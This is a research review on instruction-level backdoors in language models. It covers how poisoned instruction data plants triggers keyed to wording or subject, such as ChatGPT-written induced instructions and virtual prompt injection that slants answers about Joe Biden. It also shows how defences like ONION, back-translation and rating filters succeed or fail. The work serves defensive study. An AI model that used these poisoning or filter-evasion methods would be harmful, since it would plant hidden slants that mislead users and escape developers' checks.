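# Removing and detecting instruction-level backdoors in language models

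## What instruction-level backdoors are and how their removal is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the target output, which is the label or text the model produces in response. In an instruction-level backdoor, the trigger is in what someone asks the model to do. It can be in the wording of the instruction, the instruction's subject or task, or a conditional rule in the model's standing instructions. Earlier research mostly studied instance-level backdoors, where the trigger is in the text the model has to process, such as a rare word inserted into a film review.

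The first experiments on instruction-level backdoors date from 2023. Research on removing them has grown more slowly, and in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) still describe defences for instruction-tuned models as underexplored.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Pretraining a language model on a very large body of text yields a model that continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on pairs of instructions and responses. One pair might be a film review with the question "Is this review positive?" and the answer "no". After training on pairs from many tasks, the model follows instructions that were not in its training data.

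Good pairs are expensive to write, so organisations crowdsource them, pay outside annotators or download public collections. Anyone who contributes to such a collection can poison it by altering some examples or adding a few. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added. The developer then trains as usual, unaware of the poisoning.

Poisoning works because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the right response. Suppose a model is trained to classify reviews by sentiment, and every training example with a certain unusual instruction has the answer "positive". The model can then predict the answer from the instruction alone. Once it has learned that shortcut, it will also tend to answer "positive" when the same instruction precedes a scathing review.

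### Three forms

One kind of instruction-level backdoor is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A particular sentence triggers it, but the usual instruction for the same task does not. That sentence must appear in both the poisoned training data and the prompt when the attacker wants the effect, so a defender at least has a specific string to look for.

Another kind of backdoor is also stored in the weights, but the subject or task of the prompt triggers it. For example, the model might give a slanted answer to every question about a certain politician, however the user phrases it. Ordinary users then trigger the backdoor without knowing it, and there is no suspicious string for a filter to delete. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) call it task-level poisoning when a whole task activates the planted content. The survey *Security in the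 Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) orders trigger designs for instruction tuning in much the same way, from replaced instructions to "semantic scenarios".

A conditional rule can also be in the system prompt, the text that an operator puts before each conversation, rather than in the weights. Retraining the model does not remove such a rule because the weights do not contain it.

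### Backdoors keyed to wording

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) replaced the instruction on about 1% of the training examples in four classification datasets, or between 32 and 77 examples per dataset. They left the texts and answers unchanged. This is called clean-label poisoning because every answer is still correct for the original task, so comparing answers with texts reveals nothing wrong. The altered examples must therefore be ones whose correct answer is already the target label. In the film-review dataset SST-2, for instance, they replaced the instruction on 69 positive reviews correctly labelled "positive".

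The attacker needs an instruction that looks like a normal task description but differs enough from the original for the model to distinguish them. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write one, which they call an induced instruction. They showed it six reviews, each with the wrong label, and told it that a friend had produced these labels by following some instruction. They ruled out the standard wording, pointed out that the labels were flipped, and had ChatGPT complete a sentence stating the instruction. Their example for SST-2 is "Please read these reviews and write down your honest opinion about each one", which would hardly stand out in a crowdsourced collection.

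The table shows their results on Flan-T5, a family of instruction-following models from Google. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that yield the target output, and clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. BITE, the strongest of the five instance-level attacks in the comparison, inserts words correlated with the target label into the text.

| Dataset and task | Altered examples | Target label | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, induced instruction | ASR, induced instruction | ASR, BITE |
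|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 69 | positive | 95.61% | 95.57% | 99.31% | 53.84% |
| HateSpeech, forum posts | 77 | hateful | 92.10% | 92.25% | 94.53% | 70.96% |
| Tweet Emotion, four emotions | 32 | anger | 84.45% | 85.08% | 88.49% | 45.50% |
| TREC, six types of question | 49 | abbreviation | 97.20% | 97.00% | 99.12% | 13.57% |
| Average | | | | | 95.36% | 45.97% |

Clean accuracy hardly moves, so a developer who tests the finished model on ordinary inputs has no reason for suspicion.

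The gap between 95.36% and 45.97% was measured with correct labels and only 1% of the data poisoned, which are tight limits on the attacker. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) poisoned 10% of the data for a different model, Llama 2 7B, and a rare-word trigger in the review text reached 99.12% on SST-2. The same type of trigger reached 5.08% in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The two figures are not a clean comparison because the models and poisoning rates both differ, but they suggest that triggers can also work outside the instruction if the attacker poisons more data. Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models give the instruction more weight than the text that follows it.

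ASR also depends a good deal on how much of the instruction the attacker changes. Swapping one word for a synonym gave an average ASR of 12.40%, and inserting the nonsense word "cf" gave 21.92%. Replacing the whole instruction with an irrelevant remark about applying for a PhD gave 80.43%, although that trigger reached 27.58% on Tweet Emotion. Defenders should therefore expect complete, fluent sentences more than odd tokens.

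Three further findings affect what a defence must handle. First, a model poisoned on one dataset carried the backdoor over to 15 other datasets that the attacker had never trained it on. With the trigger present, it tended to give the original target label even where that label made no sense for the new task. Second, for triggers made of encoded or compressed text, the first tenth of the trigger was enough to produce a high ASR. Third, the target output can be a full sentence instead of a label. Xu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to answer a poisoned instruction with one of two fixed hostile sentences, and it did so 92.8% and 95.8% of the time.

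### Backdoors keyed to a subject

In virtual prompt injection the attacker makes the model act, on one subject or kind of request, as if the user had added an extra instruction that nobody in fact typed. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, define the attack by two choices. The trigger scenario is a set of instructions that share some characteristic, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The virtual prompt *p* is the unseen extra instruction, such as a request to describe Biden negatively. For a user's instruction *x*, the backdoored model then behaves as follows:

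- if *x* falls within the trigger scenario, the output is the response to *x* followed by *p*;
- otherwise, the output is the normal response to *x*.

To plant this backdoor, Yan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write instructions that call for a discussion of the chosen subject. They appended the virtual prompt to each instruction and collected answers from a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Then they deleted the virtual prompt and stored the bare instruction with the slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs learns the slant without seeing a request for it. The attack is not clean-label, since the attacker supplies the responses, and they fit their instructions less well than honest ones would.

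Yan and colleagues tested their attack on Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama. They replaced 520 of its 52,000 fine-tuning examples, or 1%, with poisoned pairs. For each subject, they gave the model 200 new instructions and had ChatGPT judge whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative. They also tried a virtual prompt that calls for a harmless marker line in any Python program, and searched the model's output on 164 programming problems for that line.

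| Behaviour the attacker wants | Unpoisoned Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Teacher model with the prompt in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Negative answers about abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Positive answers about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Marker line in Python code | 0.0% | 39.6% | 95.7% |

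The poisoned model's 44.5% is practically the full effect possible on this test. The teacher model, explicitly told to be negative about Biden, was negative in only 44.0% of its answers (last column), because some test questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for negativity. If a defence brought the figure down to 20%, almost half of the effect would remain. In the code attack, however, the poisoned model stayed far below what an explicit request achieved.

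Smaller amounts of poisoned data also worked. With 26 poisoned examples, 0.05% of the data, 26% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 52 examples 40% were. The effect levelled off once more than 1% of the data was poisoned. It also did not spread much to other questions. The marker line for Python turned up in 3.0% of answers to Java questions, and GPT-4 rated the poisoned Biden model at 5.0 out of 10 on general instructions, against 5.1 for the unpoisoned one. On questions about Biden the rating fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but a developer would see that drop only by asking about Biden.

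Such small doses can also work on newer and stronger models than Alpaca and Flan-T5, at least when the attack is keyed to a task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that adding ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones raised ASR above 70% in 11 of 12 open-weight models, in the configuration that most favored the attacker.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Nearly all experiments on defences report two numbers. For a classification task they are:

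ASR = (triggered test inputs that the model gives the target label, among those whose true label is a different one) / (all triggered test inputs whose true label is a different one)

Clean accuracy = (test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly) / (all test inputs without the trigger)

If the target label is "positive", the first formula counts only negative reviews, because a positive review that the model labels positive is no evidence of a backdoor.

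Free text has no true label to exclude, so the denominator is all triggered prompts, and evaluators must decide what counts as the target output. Sun and colleagues search for the planted word or phrase, which is mechanical and easy to repeat. Yan and colleagues use ChatGPT to judge tone, and its judgement can be wrong. The names of the measures can also be misleading. In their experiment on virtual prompt injection, Mo and colleagues use the label ASR for the share of negative answers on the attacked subject, and the label for clean accuracy for the share on a contrasting subject.

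A defence does well if the ASR that remains after it, called the residual ASR, is low and clean accuracy has not dropped much. Both conditions are necessary because a model that answered at random would have lost its backdoor but also its ability to do the task.

### The share of the effect removed

Residual ASR can make a successful defence look like a failure, because the rate for an unpoisoned model is often above zero. Unpoisoned Alpaca, for example, gave positive answers to 82.5% of the questions about Biden. A defence that brought the poisoned model from 93.0% back to 82.5% would have undone the attack completely, but the residual ASR would still be 82.5%.

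A better question is how much of the attack's own contribution the defence has taken away:

Share removed = (before − after) / (before − clean model's rate)

Here "before" and "after" are the poisoned model's ASR without and with the defence. The clean model's rate is how often a model trained on unpoisoned data gives the target output on the same triggered inputs. In an invented example, a poisoned model gives the target label on 90% of triggered inputs, a defence cuts this to 30%, and a clean model gives the target label on 10% of the same inputs. The share removed is (90 − 30) / (90 − 10) = 60 / 80, or 75%. If the clean model's rate were 30% instead, the share removed would be 60 / 60, or 100%, even though the residual ASR would still be 30%.

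The share removed is this report's own measure, but its denominator resembles a published one. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed the attack success rate difference, which is the absolute difference between the ASR of a poisoned model and that of a clean model on the same triggered test set. That difference was meant to measure how strong an attack is, while the share removed measures how well a defence works.

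The measure becomes unreliable when the attack raised the rate only slightly. For positive answers about Biden, the denominator is 10.5 percentage points, so with 200 test questions, a change in two answers moves the share by almost ten points. The share can also exceed 100% if the defence pushes the model below the clean model's rate. This is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that now refuses to say anything favourable about Biden has acquired a new slant.

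### The missing baseline

All this requires a measurement of the clean model's rate. Yan and colleagues measured it for virtual prompt injection. Mo and colleagues also measured it when they repeated the attack on Llama 2 7B, and their clean model answered negatively in 1.13% of cases about Biden and 5.85% of cases about OpenAI. The clean rate is less well measured for triggers in the wording of an instruction.

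The appendix of Mo and colleagues' paper gives an example of a poisoned SST-2 prompt. Its instruction is written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits that anyone can reverse, and decodes to "Assign the opposite sentiment of the reviews." The test counts an attack as successful when the model calls a negative review positive. But a clean model that could read the string and followed the instruction would do the same, and would be counted in the ASR as backdoored.

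Neither paper reports the ASR of an unpoisoned model, which would settle the question. Xu and colleagues' main table gives the unpoisoned model's clean accuracy on all four datasets but has a dash for its ASR. They had already trained those models, so measuring it would have taken only one more evaluation. Mo and colleagues' table of results against instruction triggers has no row for an unpoisoned model.

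It is hard to say how much this distorts the published numbers, but results from Mo and colleagues offer some clues. They describe the base64 trigger as an encoded version of the induced instruction. On SST-2, they measured an undefended ASR for Flan-T5-large of 95.00% with the encoded version and just 21.05% with the induced instruction in plain English. If the model were simply obeying the instruction, the plain version should have done at least as well. An MD5 hash of the instruction reached 87.60%, although a model cannot obey an instruction it cannot recover from the hash. A learned shortcut therefore seems the more likely explanation for most of the effect in Flan-T5. Even the hash does not guarantee a clean rate of zero, however, since a clean model that sees gibberish and a review might still say "positive" some of the time.

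There is a second difficulty with the same figures. Xu and colleagues had reported 99.31% for an attack of the same name, on the same dataset and the same family of models, but Mo and colleagues found 21.05%. The wording may have differed, since the SST-2 instruction that Xu and colleagues print asks for an honest opinion, not the opposite sentiment. Whatever the reason, a defence has little to remove when the attack starts at 21.05%.

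The baseline matters more for more capable models. On Llama 3 8B, Mo and colleagues report an undefended ASR of 100% for the induced instruction on SST-2. If that instruction asked for the opposite sentiment, much of the 100% could come from the model simply following the instruction, as instruction tuning trains it to do.

Shen and colleagues showed how large such an error can get for instance-level triggers. They trained one copy of BERT, an older text classifier, on clean SST-2 data and another on poisoned data, then gave both the same triggered reviews. When the trigger was a rare word, the clean copy gave the target label 8.92% of the time and the poisoned copy 100%, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the ASR. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the figures were 25.46% and 98.18%. When the trigger was a writing style, such as poetry or biblical prose, the clean copy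 already gave the target label on 79% to 85% of the reviews, depending on the style, and the poisoned copy on 91% to 95%. Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the clean copy's high rates on style triggers. Rewriting a review in verse can produce text so unlike the training data that any model misjudges it, and it can also change the review's meaning so that the target label becomes correct.

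Replacing an instruction leaves the review unchanged, so these two explanations do not carry over directly, but the general lesson still applies. Without a clean rate, the share of the backdoor removed cannot be calculated, and a residual ASR of 20% might come from a surviving backdoor or match what an unpoisoned model would have produced. The safest reading of such a figure is an upper limit on what is left of the backdoor.

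## Filtering out unusual text, and why instruction triggers pass

The simplest defence against a backdoor is to remove the trigger before the model reads it. A defender can clean each prompt before it reaches a trained model, or clean the training data so that the model never learns the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, as long as it differs measurably from ordinary text. Researchers designed the best-known of these filters in 2020 and 2021 for small text classifiers and instance-level triggers such as "cf", and later tried them on instructions.

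### ONION: deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, start from the observation that a nonsense word makes a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which describes how badly a language model predicts a text. If the language model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, each in light of the words before it, then:

perplexity = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

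If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Less predictable words push it up. The filter then works as follows:

1. Compute the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole text with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.
2. Delete the word *w*ᵢ and compute the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what is left. Do this for each word in turn.
3. Give each word the suspicion score *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ.
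4. Delete every word whose score exceeds a threshold, and pass the remaining text to the model.

Qi and colleagues set the threshold on clean validation texts, as low as they can without hurting the model's accuracy.

Suppose a language model gives each word of "a very dull film" a probability of 1 in 10. An attacker then inserts "cf" before "film". The model gives "cf" a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the probability of "film" drops to 1 in 1,000 because it now follows nonsense. The perplexity of the text rises from 10 to 158.

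| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 10 | 148 |
| "film" | 100 | 58 |
| "a", "very" or "dull" | 316 | −158 |

The filter deletes only "cf" at a threshold of 100, but at 50 it would also delete "film", a harmless word next to the trigger.

The instruction "Please write down your honest opinion" also has a perplexity of 10 if each word has a probability of 1 in 10. Deleting "honest" leaves an equally fluent sentence, so its score is 0. Deleting "write" leaves "Please down your honest opinion". If "down" now has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises to 40 and the score is −30. Even if "honest" had a probability of 1 in 1,000, its score would be only about 12. The filter deletes nothing, and the whole trigger reaches the model.

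Qi and colleagues designed the filter for rare words, and it did fairly well on them. In a test on a backdoored BERT classifier with SST-2 film reviews, it cut the ASR from 100% to 38.05% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The trigger word survived in 222 of the 912 triggered reviews, and the attack succeeded on all of them, so deleting other words did not help. The filter deleted the trigger from the other 690, and the attack succeeded on 18.12% of those.

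### RAP and back-translation

ONION needs a separate perplexity calculation for every word of every prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) object to this amount of computation in *RAP*, and note that the method fails when the trigger is a long sentence. Their defence tests how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when text is added, rather than how natural the input reads. Adding a strongly negative remark to a review should lower the model's confidence in "positive" if that answer came only from the review's content, but should hardly change it if a trigger caused the answer.

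RAP uses a single rare word instead of a remark. The defender adjusts the numbers that represent this word inside the model until adding it to clean positive reviews lowers the probability of "positive" by at least a chosen amount, such as 0.1. At test time, the defender runs each input that the model calls positive with and without the word, and rejects it if the probability falls by less than a threshold. In a hypothetical example, a clean review might go from 0.95 to 0.70 and pass, while a triggered one goes from 0.99 to 0.98 and is rejected. The defender sets the threshold according to the share of clean inputs they are willing to reject by mistake. RAP requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

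Back-translation is a cruder method in which the defender translates the prompt into another language and back, hoping to remove the trigger but keep the meaning. It requires no access to the model. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024), its inventors designed it for triggers that consist of an unusual sentence structure.

### Results on instruction triggers

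Xu and colleagues tested ONION against all their attacks. The table shows some of the reductions in ASR they report, in percentage points.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HateSpeech | Tweet Emotion | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced instruction | 1.07 | 3.52 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Instruction in biblical style | 0.73 | 8.98 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Instruction with unusual syntax | 0.51 | 5.85 | 0.27 | 2.18 |
| Label word inserted into the instruction | 2.05 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
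| "flip" in angle brackets, inserted into the instruction | 4.02 | 6.14 | 6.81 | 7.38 |
| "cf" inserted into the instruction | 5.85 | 7.58 | 3.64 | 0.20 |
| Rare word inserted into the text | 7.09 | 5.10 | 12.50 | 0.20 |

ONION clearly did almost nothing against the induced instruction. The comparison with rare words is less informative than it looks, because those attacks were weak even without a defense. Placing a rare word in the text gave an ASR of only 5.08% on SST-2.

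The reported reduction of 7.09 points is larger than that 5.08%, but an ASR cannot fall below zero. In five cells of the full table, the reduction exceeds the undefended ASR that Xu and colleagues give elsewhere for the same attack and dataset. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or different models, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

Mo and colleagues give the rates before and after. They tested ONION and back-translation (English to Chinese and back, with Google's translator) as baselines for their own defence, which places clean examples in the prompt. The model was Flan-T5-large with 1% of its training data poisoned. These are the ASRs on SST-2:

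| Instruction trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced instruction | 21.05% | 19.98% | 33.77% |
| Biblical style | 97.04% | 92.36% | 19.08% |
| Unusual syntax | 93.09% | 92.58% | 85.41% |
| Encoded in base64 | 95.00% | 94.22% | 94.40% |
| MD5 hash | 87.60% | 85.83% | 88.71% |
| Compressed by ChatGPT | 79.28% | 78.92% | 70.50% |

Back-translation worked much better than the other defence against the biblical style, presumably because words like "Prithee" and "thine" are lost when the text is translated into Chinese and back. It also cut that trigger's attack success rate to 27.11% on Tweet Emotion and 8.55% on TREC. Plain English triggers are harder to remove because a good translator tends to return something close to the original sentence. Even so, the induced instruction's success rate fell from 84.35% to 50.51% on Tweet Emotion and from 95.51% to 36.66%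 on TREC. Clean accuracy usually dropped by no more than about three points. Back-translation is therefore a partial defence against instructions written in ordinary language, but close to useless against hashes and base64, which a translator would probably leave unchanged.

### The exception on Tweet Emotion

In one notable result for ONION, Mo and colleagues report that it cut the ASR of the biblical-style instruction on Tweet Emotion from 83.42% to 53.18%. This could be a real success, because the instruction begins "Record thou the sincere emotion", and a language model may well assign "thou" a low enough probability for ONION to delete it. But the SST-2 version contains "Prithee", "hereby" and "thine", and its ASR stayed above 92%.

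A clerical error seems more likely. The two papers share three authors, and both report ONION results for the same three kinds of rewritten instruction on the same three datasets. In seven of these nine cases, the reported falls match to a hundredth of a point. The exceptions are the biblical style on SST-2 and on Tweet Emotion, where Mo and colleagues report falls of 4.68 and 30.24 points and Xu and colleagues report 0.73 and 0.75.

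The SST-2 figure after ONION, 92.36%, is 0.73 points below 93.09%, the starting rate of the trigger with unusual syntax. The Tweet Emotion figure, 53.18%, is just below 53.53%, the starting rate of that trigger on that dataset. Someone seems to have computed these two biblical-style figures from the wrong row. If so, ONION had no notable success against any rewritten instruction on these three datasets.

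Because the two tables match, they probably come from the same experiments, so they count as only one piece of evidence that ONION fails on instructions.

### Which explanations hold up

Mo and colleagues attribute the failure to fluent wording, because ONION looks for odd tokens and these triggers are natural sentences. Results on instance-level triggers, which are placed in the input rather than the instruction, support this explanation. With Llama 2 7B on SST-2, ONION cut the attack success rate of a rare-word trigger from 99.12% to 40.68%, but that of a fixed sentence inserted into the review only from 99.01% to 94.20%. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) also reports that ONION missed most triggers that keep a sentence's syntax intact.

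However, this protection is only partial. In Qi and colleagues' original experiments on BERT, filtering lowered the ASR of a fixed-sentence trigger by 24.40 points on film reviews and 63.39 points on news articles, from 100% in both cases.

Another explanation is that an instruction has no single decisive word. Qi and colleagues found that ONION removed an average of only 0.76 trigger words and 0.57 ordinary words from each triggered review. That is enough if the trigger is one word, but the induced instruction for SST-2 has 13 words, and removing one leaves the sentence nearly unchanged.

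Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, provide some evidence that a nearly complete trigger can still work. They poisoned small Flan-T5 models with short phrases placed after the review. When the phrase was "Give your honest opinion", replacing "honest" with "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" at test time left the ASR on SST-2 between 95.61% and 99.78%. These replacements meant much the same as the original word, however, and deleting the word may have a larger effect.

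Xu and colleagues cut off the last 15%, 50% or 90% of their encoded and compressed triggers at test time, and even the remaining tenth gave a high ASR on both SST-2 and HateSpeech. These triggers are therefore highly redundant, and a filter would have to delete nearly all of a trigger to stop the backdoor from working.

This result does not hold for ordinary sentences. Xu and colleagues truncated only the encoded versions, and Raghuram and colleagues found the opposite with a plain phrase. A model poisoned with "tell me seriously" had an ASR of 99.23% on SST-2 with the full phrase and 20.94% with "seriously" alone. An unpoisoned model gave the target label on 9.87% of inputs with the full phrase. Measured against that baseline, shortening the trigger to one word removed about 88% of the backdoor's effect. Plain-language triggers seem to tolerate small edits but not large ones, so a defence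 that rewrites the whole prompt is more likely to work than ONION, which makes small edits.

ONION and back-translation process one prompt at a time and ignore labels, so they can't have failed because the poisoned examples are correctly labelled or because instructions normally repeat across a dataset. Those two facts do help a poisoned example get past someone reading the dataset.

Xu and colleagues found that instruction attacks also persisted under RAP, although they plot the reductions without giving numbers. Correct labels might help explain this, since RAP does not depend on odd wording. Yang and colleagues derive RAP from a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to texts of every class and labels them all with the target. This teaches the model to ignore the rest of the text when the trigger is present. Their backdoored model classified 99.56% of inputs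 as positive even when these were random words plus "cf". In clean-label poisoning, the trigger never appears with a text that contradicts the label, so the model's prediction may be less firm and the gap that RAP measures may be smaller. No experiment has isolated this effect.

### Encoded strings

Fluency cannot explain the results for base64 and MD5. A hash is extremely improbable text, yet ONION left the ASR at 85.83% on SST-2. On TREC, the ASR rose slightly, from 43.18% to 44.86%.

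Instruction triggers may pass partly because of how the filter divides text. Qi and colleagues describe deleting words, but *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which reuses ONION as a detector, describes deleting tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits its input. The difference is large for a hash. Suppose a prompt consists of a string of 30 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a review of 20 words, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The perplexity of the whole prompt is 398. Deleting one token from the string lowers it to 391, for a score of 7, far below a threshold of 100. Deleting the entire string as one word would lower it to 100, for a score of 298, and the filter would remove the trigger completely. Because the method compares each token with its surroundings, it finds no outlier when the surrounding tokens are equally unusual. The few tokens it does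 delete hardly matter, since a tenth of the string is enough to activate the backdoor.

This account is plausible but unproven, and the "flip" row in Xu and colleagues' table raises doubts about it. The word "flip" in angle brackets is a single conspicuous insertion, the kind ONION is designed to catch. On TREC, this trigger had an undefended ASR of 96.88% in the main experiments, and ONION reportedly lowered ASR by 7.38 points. The threshold may have been too cautious, or the filter may have been applied to the text but not the instruction, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

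In Mo and colleagues' tests on SST-2, ONION lowered the clean accuracy of the Flan-T5 models by less than five points and that of Llama 2 by between six and nine. This is weak evidence that ONION deleted fewer words in the Flan-T5 runs, because the models may also differ in how well they cope with missing words.

An easier way to stop encoded instructions is to measure the perplexity of the whole instruction, without deleting anything. It should be far higher for a hash than for an English sentence. This check would not work against the induced instruction.

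Lowering the threshold can also reduce clean accuracy. On TREC, with a Llama 2 model poisoned by rare words, ONION reduced the ASR from 99.19% to 7.74%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.20% to 71.80%. The questions are short, so deleting a word or two can destroy their meaning.

### Searching the training data for outliers

A filter with access to the whole training set can use information that no single prompt contains about which words go with which answers. BKI, an early example from 2020 that Qi and colleagues use for comparison, looks for words that are both frequent and salient and drops every training example that contains them. Recurring instructions do become a problem here, because the words of a legitimate instruction may also be frequent and salient.

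Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by comparing classes. After discarding common words such as "and", they score each remaining word *w* for a suspected target label *t*:

LLR(*w*; *t*) = log [ P(*w* | label is *t*) / P(*w* | label is not *t*) ]

Here P is the word's share of all words in examples with that label, and LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. A word from the standard instruction scores about zero because it occurs equally often in both classes, while a word the attacker added only to positive reviews scores high.

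The defender then takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps a hundred, and inserts each into training examples of the other class. If one flips most of the trained model's answers, the defender has found the trigger. The defender repeats the search for every label because the target label is unknown. The method needs the suspect model as well as its training data.

Raghuram and colleagues tested this on Flan-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, trained on SST-2. They added the word "Seriously" between the review and the instruction in 5% of the positive examples. This gave an ASR of 93.86%, against 6.58% for an unpoisoned model. "Seriously" also had the highest score of any word, 2.71 against 2.34 for the runner-up, and flipped far more answers than any other leading candidate. Its score was a clear outlier even when they poisoned 1% of the positive examples. The search raised no false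 alarm for the negative label.

Keeping the labels correct makes the trigger easier to detect, because the attacker then adds it only to examples of the target class, and the score measures that imbalance. Suppose positive and negative reviews contain equally many words, and "honest" occurs five times in each class. Replacing the instruction on 69 positive examples with one that contains "honest" raises the positive count to 74, and the ratio to almost 15. Raghuram and colleagues found that the threshold must be looser, which leaves more candidates to test, when the attacker also changes the answers (dirty-label poisoning) or varies the trigger with synonyms.

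This is the most promising filter for triggers in the wording, but Raghuram and colleagues tested it on inserted words and not on rewritten instructions, where the second stage could well fail. "Honest" might top the ranking and still flip few answers when inserted alone, just as "seriously" lost most of its effect without the rest of its phrase. The researchers suggest extending the score to pairs and triples of words.

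For a classification dataset, it may be simpler to group the examples by instruction and look at the labels in each group. If half the reviews are positive, the chance that 69 chosen at random are all positive is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁰. An attacker could respond by using many instructions a few times each, although the model might then learn the backdoor less reliably.

All of this assumes a small set of labels. Counting words by class makes little sense when the answers are paragraphs, as they are in most data for training assistants. Backdoors triggered by a subject or task are even harder to detect because, as Sun and colleagues note, they have no span of text to insert or remove. A question about Joe Biden, for example, is still about him after back-translation. Only the answer in such a poisoned example might look unusual, and neither ONION nor back-translation examines answers.

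## Rating instruction data with a language model

A language model that reads question and answer together might notice that a slanted answer about Joe Biden contains something the question did not ask for, even though the answer has no odd words. Yan and colleagues tested a filter based on this idea against their own attack, virtual prompt injection. Before training, ChatGPT rates every instruction-response pair for accuracy, and the developer drops the pairs with low ratings.

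### Why poisoned pairs can look mismatched

The filter comes from AlpaGasus, a 2023 method for training a better model on less data. ChatGPT receives the instruction, any input and the response. It rates the response from 0 to 5 and then explains the rating. Yan and colleagues used the AlpaGasus prompt and cut-off score unchanged, so they did not tune the filter to their attack.

The filter can work because the poisoned response follows a request that the attacker has deleted. In the code attack, the attacker asked the teacher model to insert a line printing "pwned!". Without that request, the training example is a programming task whose solution contains an unrequested line. In the attacks on opinions, the attacker asked for a "subtly more" negative or positive tone, which is harder to spot.

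GPT-4's ratings of the teacher model's answers give an idea of how visible each slant is. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers written with and without the hidden request on a scale of 1 to 10, always as responses to the plain question. The request for negativity about Biden lowered the average from 7.8 to 5.7, but the request for positivity lowered it only to 7.2. GPT-4 rated answers to test questions rather than the poisoned examples, but the same teacher wrote both under the same hidden requests.

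### How much poison the filter removed

The original dataset had 52,002 examples, about 520 of them poisoned. Yan and colleagues report its size and poisoning rate after filtering, so the number of remaining poisoned examples can be calculated. For negative answers about Biden, for example, 9,170 examples remained and 0.15% of them, or about 14, were poisoned.

| Behaviour the attacker wants | Examples left | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples left | Share of poison removed | Fall in GPT-4's rating of the teacher |
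|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers about OpenAI | 9,139 | 0.03% | 3 | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| Marker line in Python code | 9,142 | 0.07% | 6 | 98.8% | not rated |
| Positive answers about OpenAI | 9,148 | 0.13% | 12 | 97.7% | 1.1 |
| Negative answers about Joe Biden | 9,170 | 0.15% | 14 | 97.3% | 2.1 |
| Negative answers about abortion | 9,199 | 0.70% | 64 | 87.7% | 0.8 |
| Positive answers about abortion | 9,217 | 0.90% | 83 | 84.0% | 0.6 |
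| Positive answers about Joe Biden | 9,260 | 1.14% | 106 | 79.6% | 0.6 |

The filter also discarded about 82% of the clean examples, so the high removal rates, including those in the bottom rows, don't by themselves show that it detected poisoning. Deleting examples at random at that rate would have left about 92 of the 520 poisoned ones, give or take nine. The 83 survivors for positive answers about abortion and the 106 for positive answers about Biden are both within the range that chance could produce. In the Biden setting, the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14% because the filter discarded a slightly larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. ChatGPT's ratings therefore did essentially nothing to separate poisoned from clean examples in these two settings.

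In the top four rows, however, the ratings clearly worked. The last column suggests a reason. The filter generally removed more poison where the hidden request made the answers visibly worse. Without a hidden request, the teacher model's answers about Biden were usually positive anyway, so slightly more positive ones would hardly look inaccurate.

That failure is not very serious, because the attack had added only about ten percentage points to the share of positive answers. The filter's failure on abortion matters more. It did hardly better than chance there, although the attack had raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%.

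### The effect after retraining

Yan and colleagues then trained Alpaca 7B on the filtered data. They plot the resulting rates without giving the values, but report that in the top four settings of the table, the hidden behaviour fell to a level comparable with that of a clean model, so the share removed was close to 100%. In the other three, the defence still weakened the attack, but less successfully.

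Filtering reduced negative answers about Biden more than the poisoning rate would suggest. The filtered dataset's rate was 0.15%, above the 0.1% that had made 40% of answers negative with the full dataset, yet the effect almost disappeared. The number of poisoned examples seems to be a better guide than the rate, since only 14 were left after filtering, compared with 52 in the full dataset at 0.1%. This would also explain how the filter could weaken the positive slant on Biden while the poisoning rate went up.

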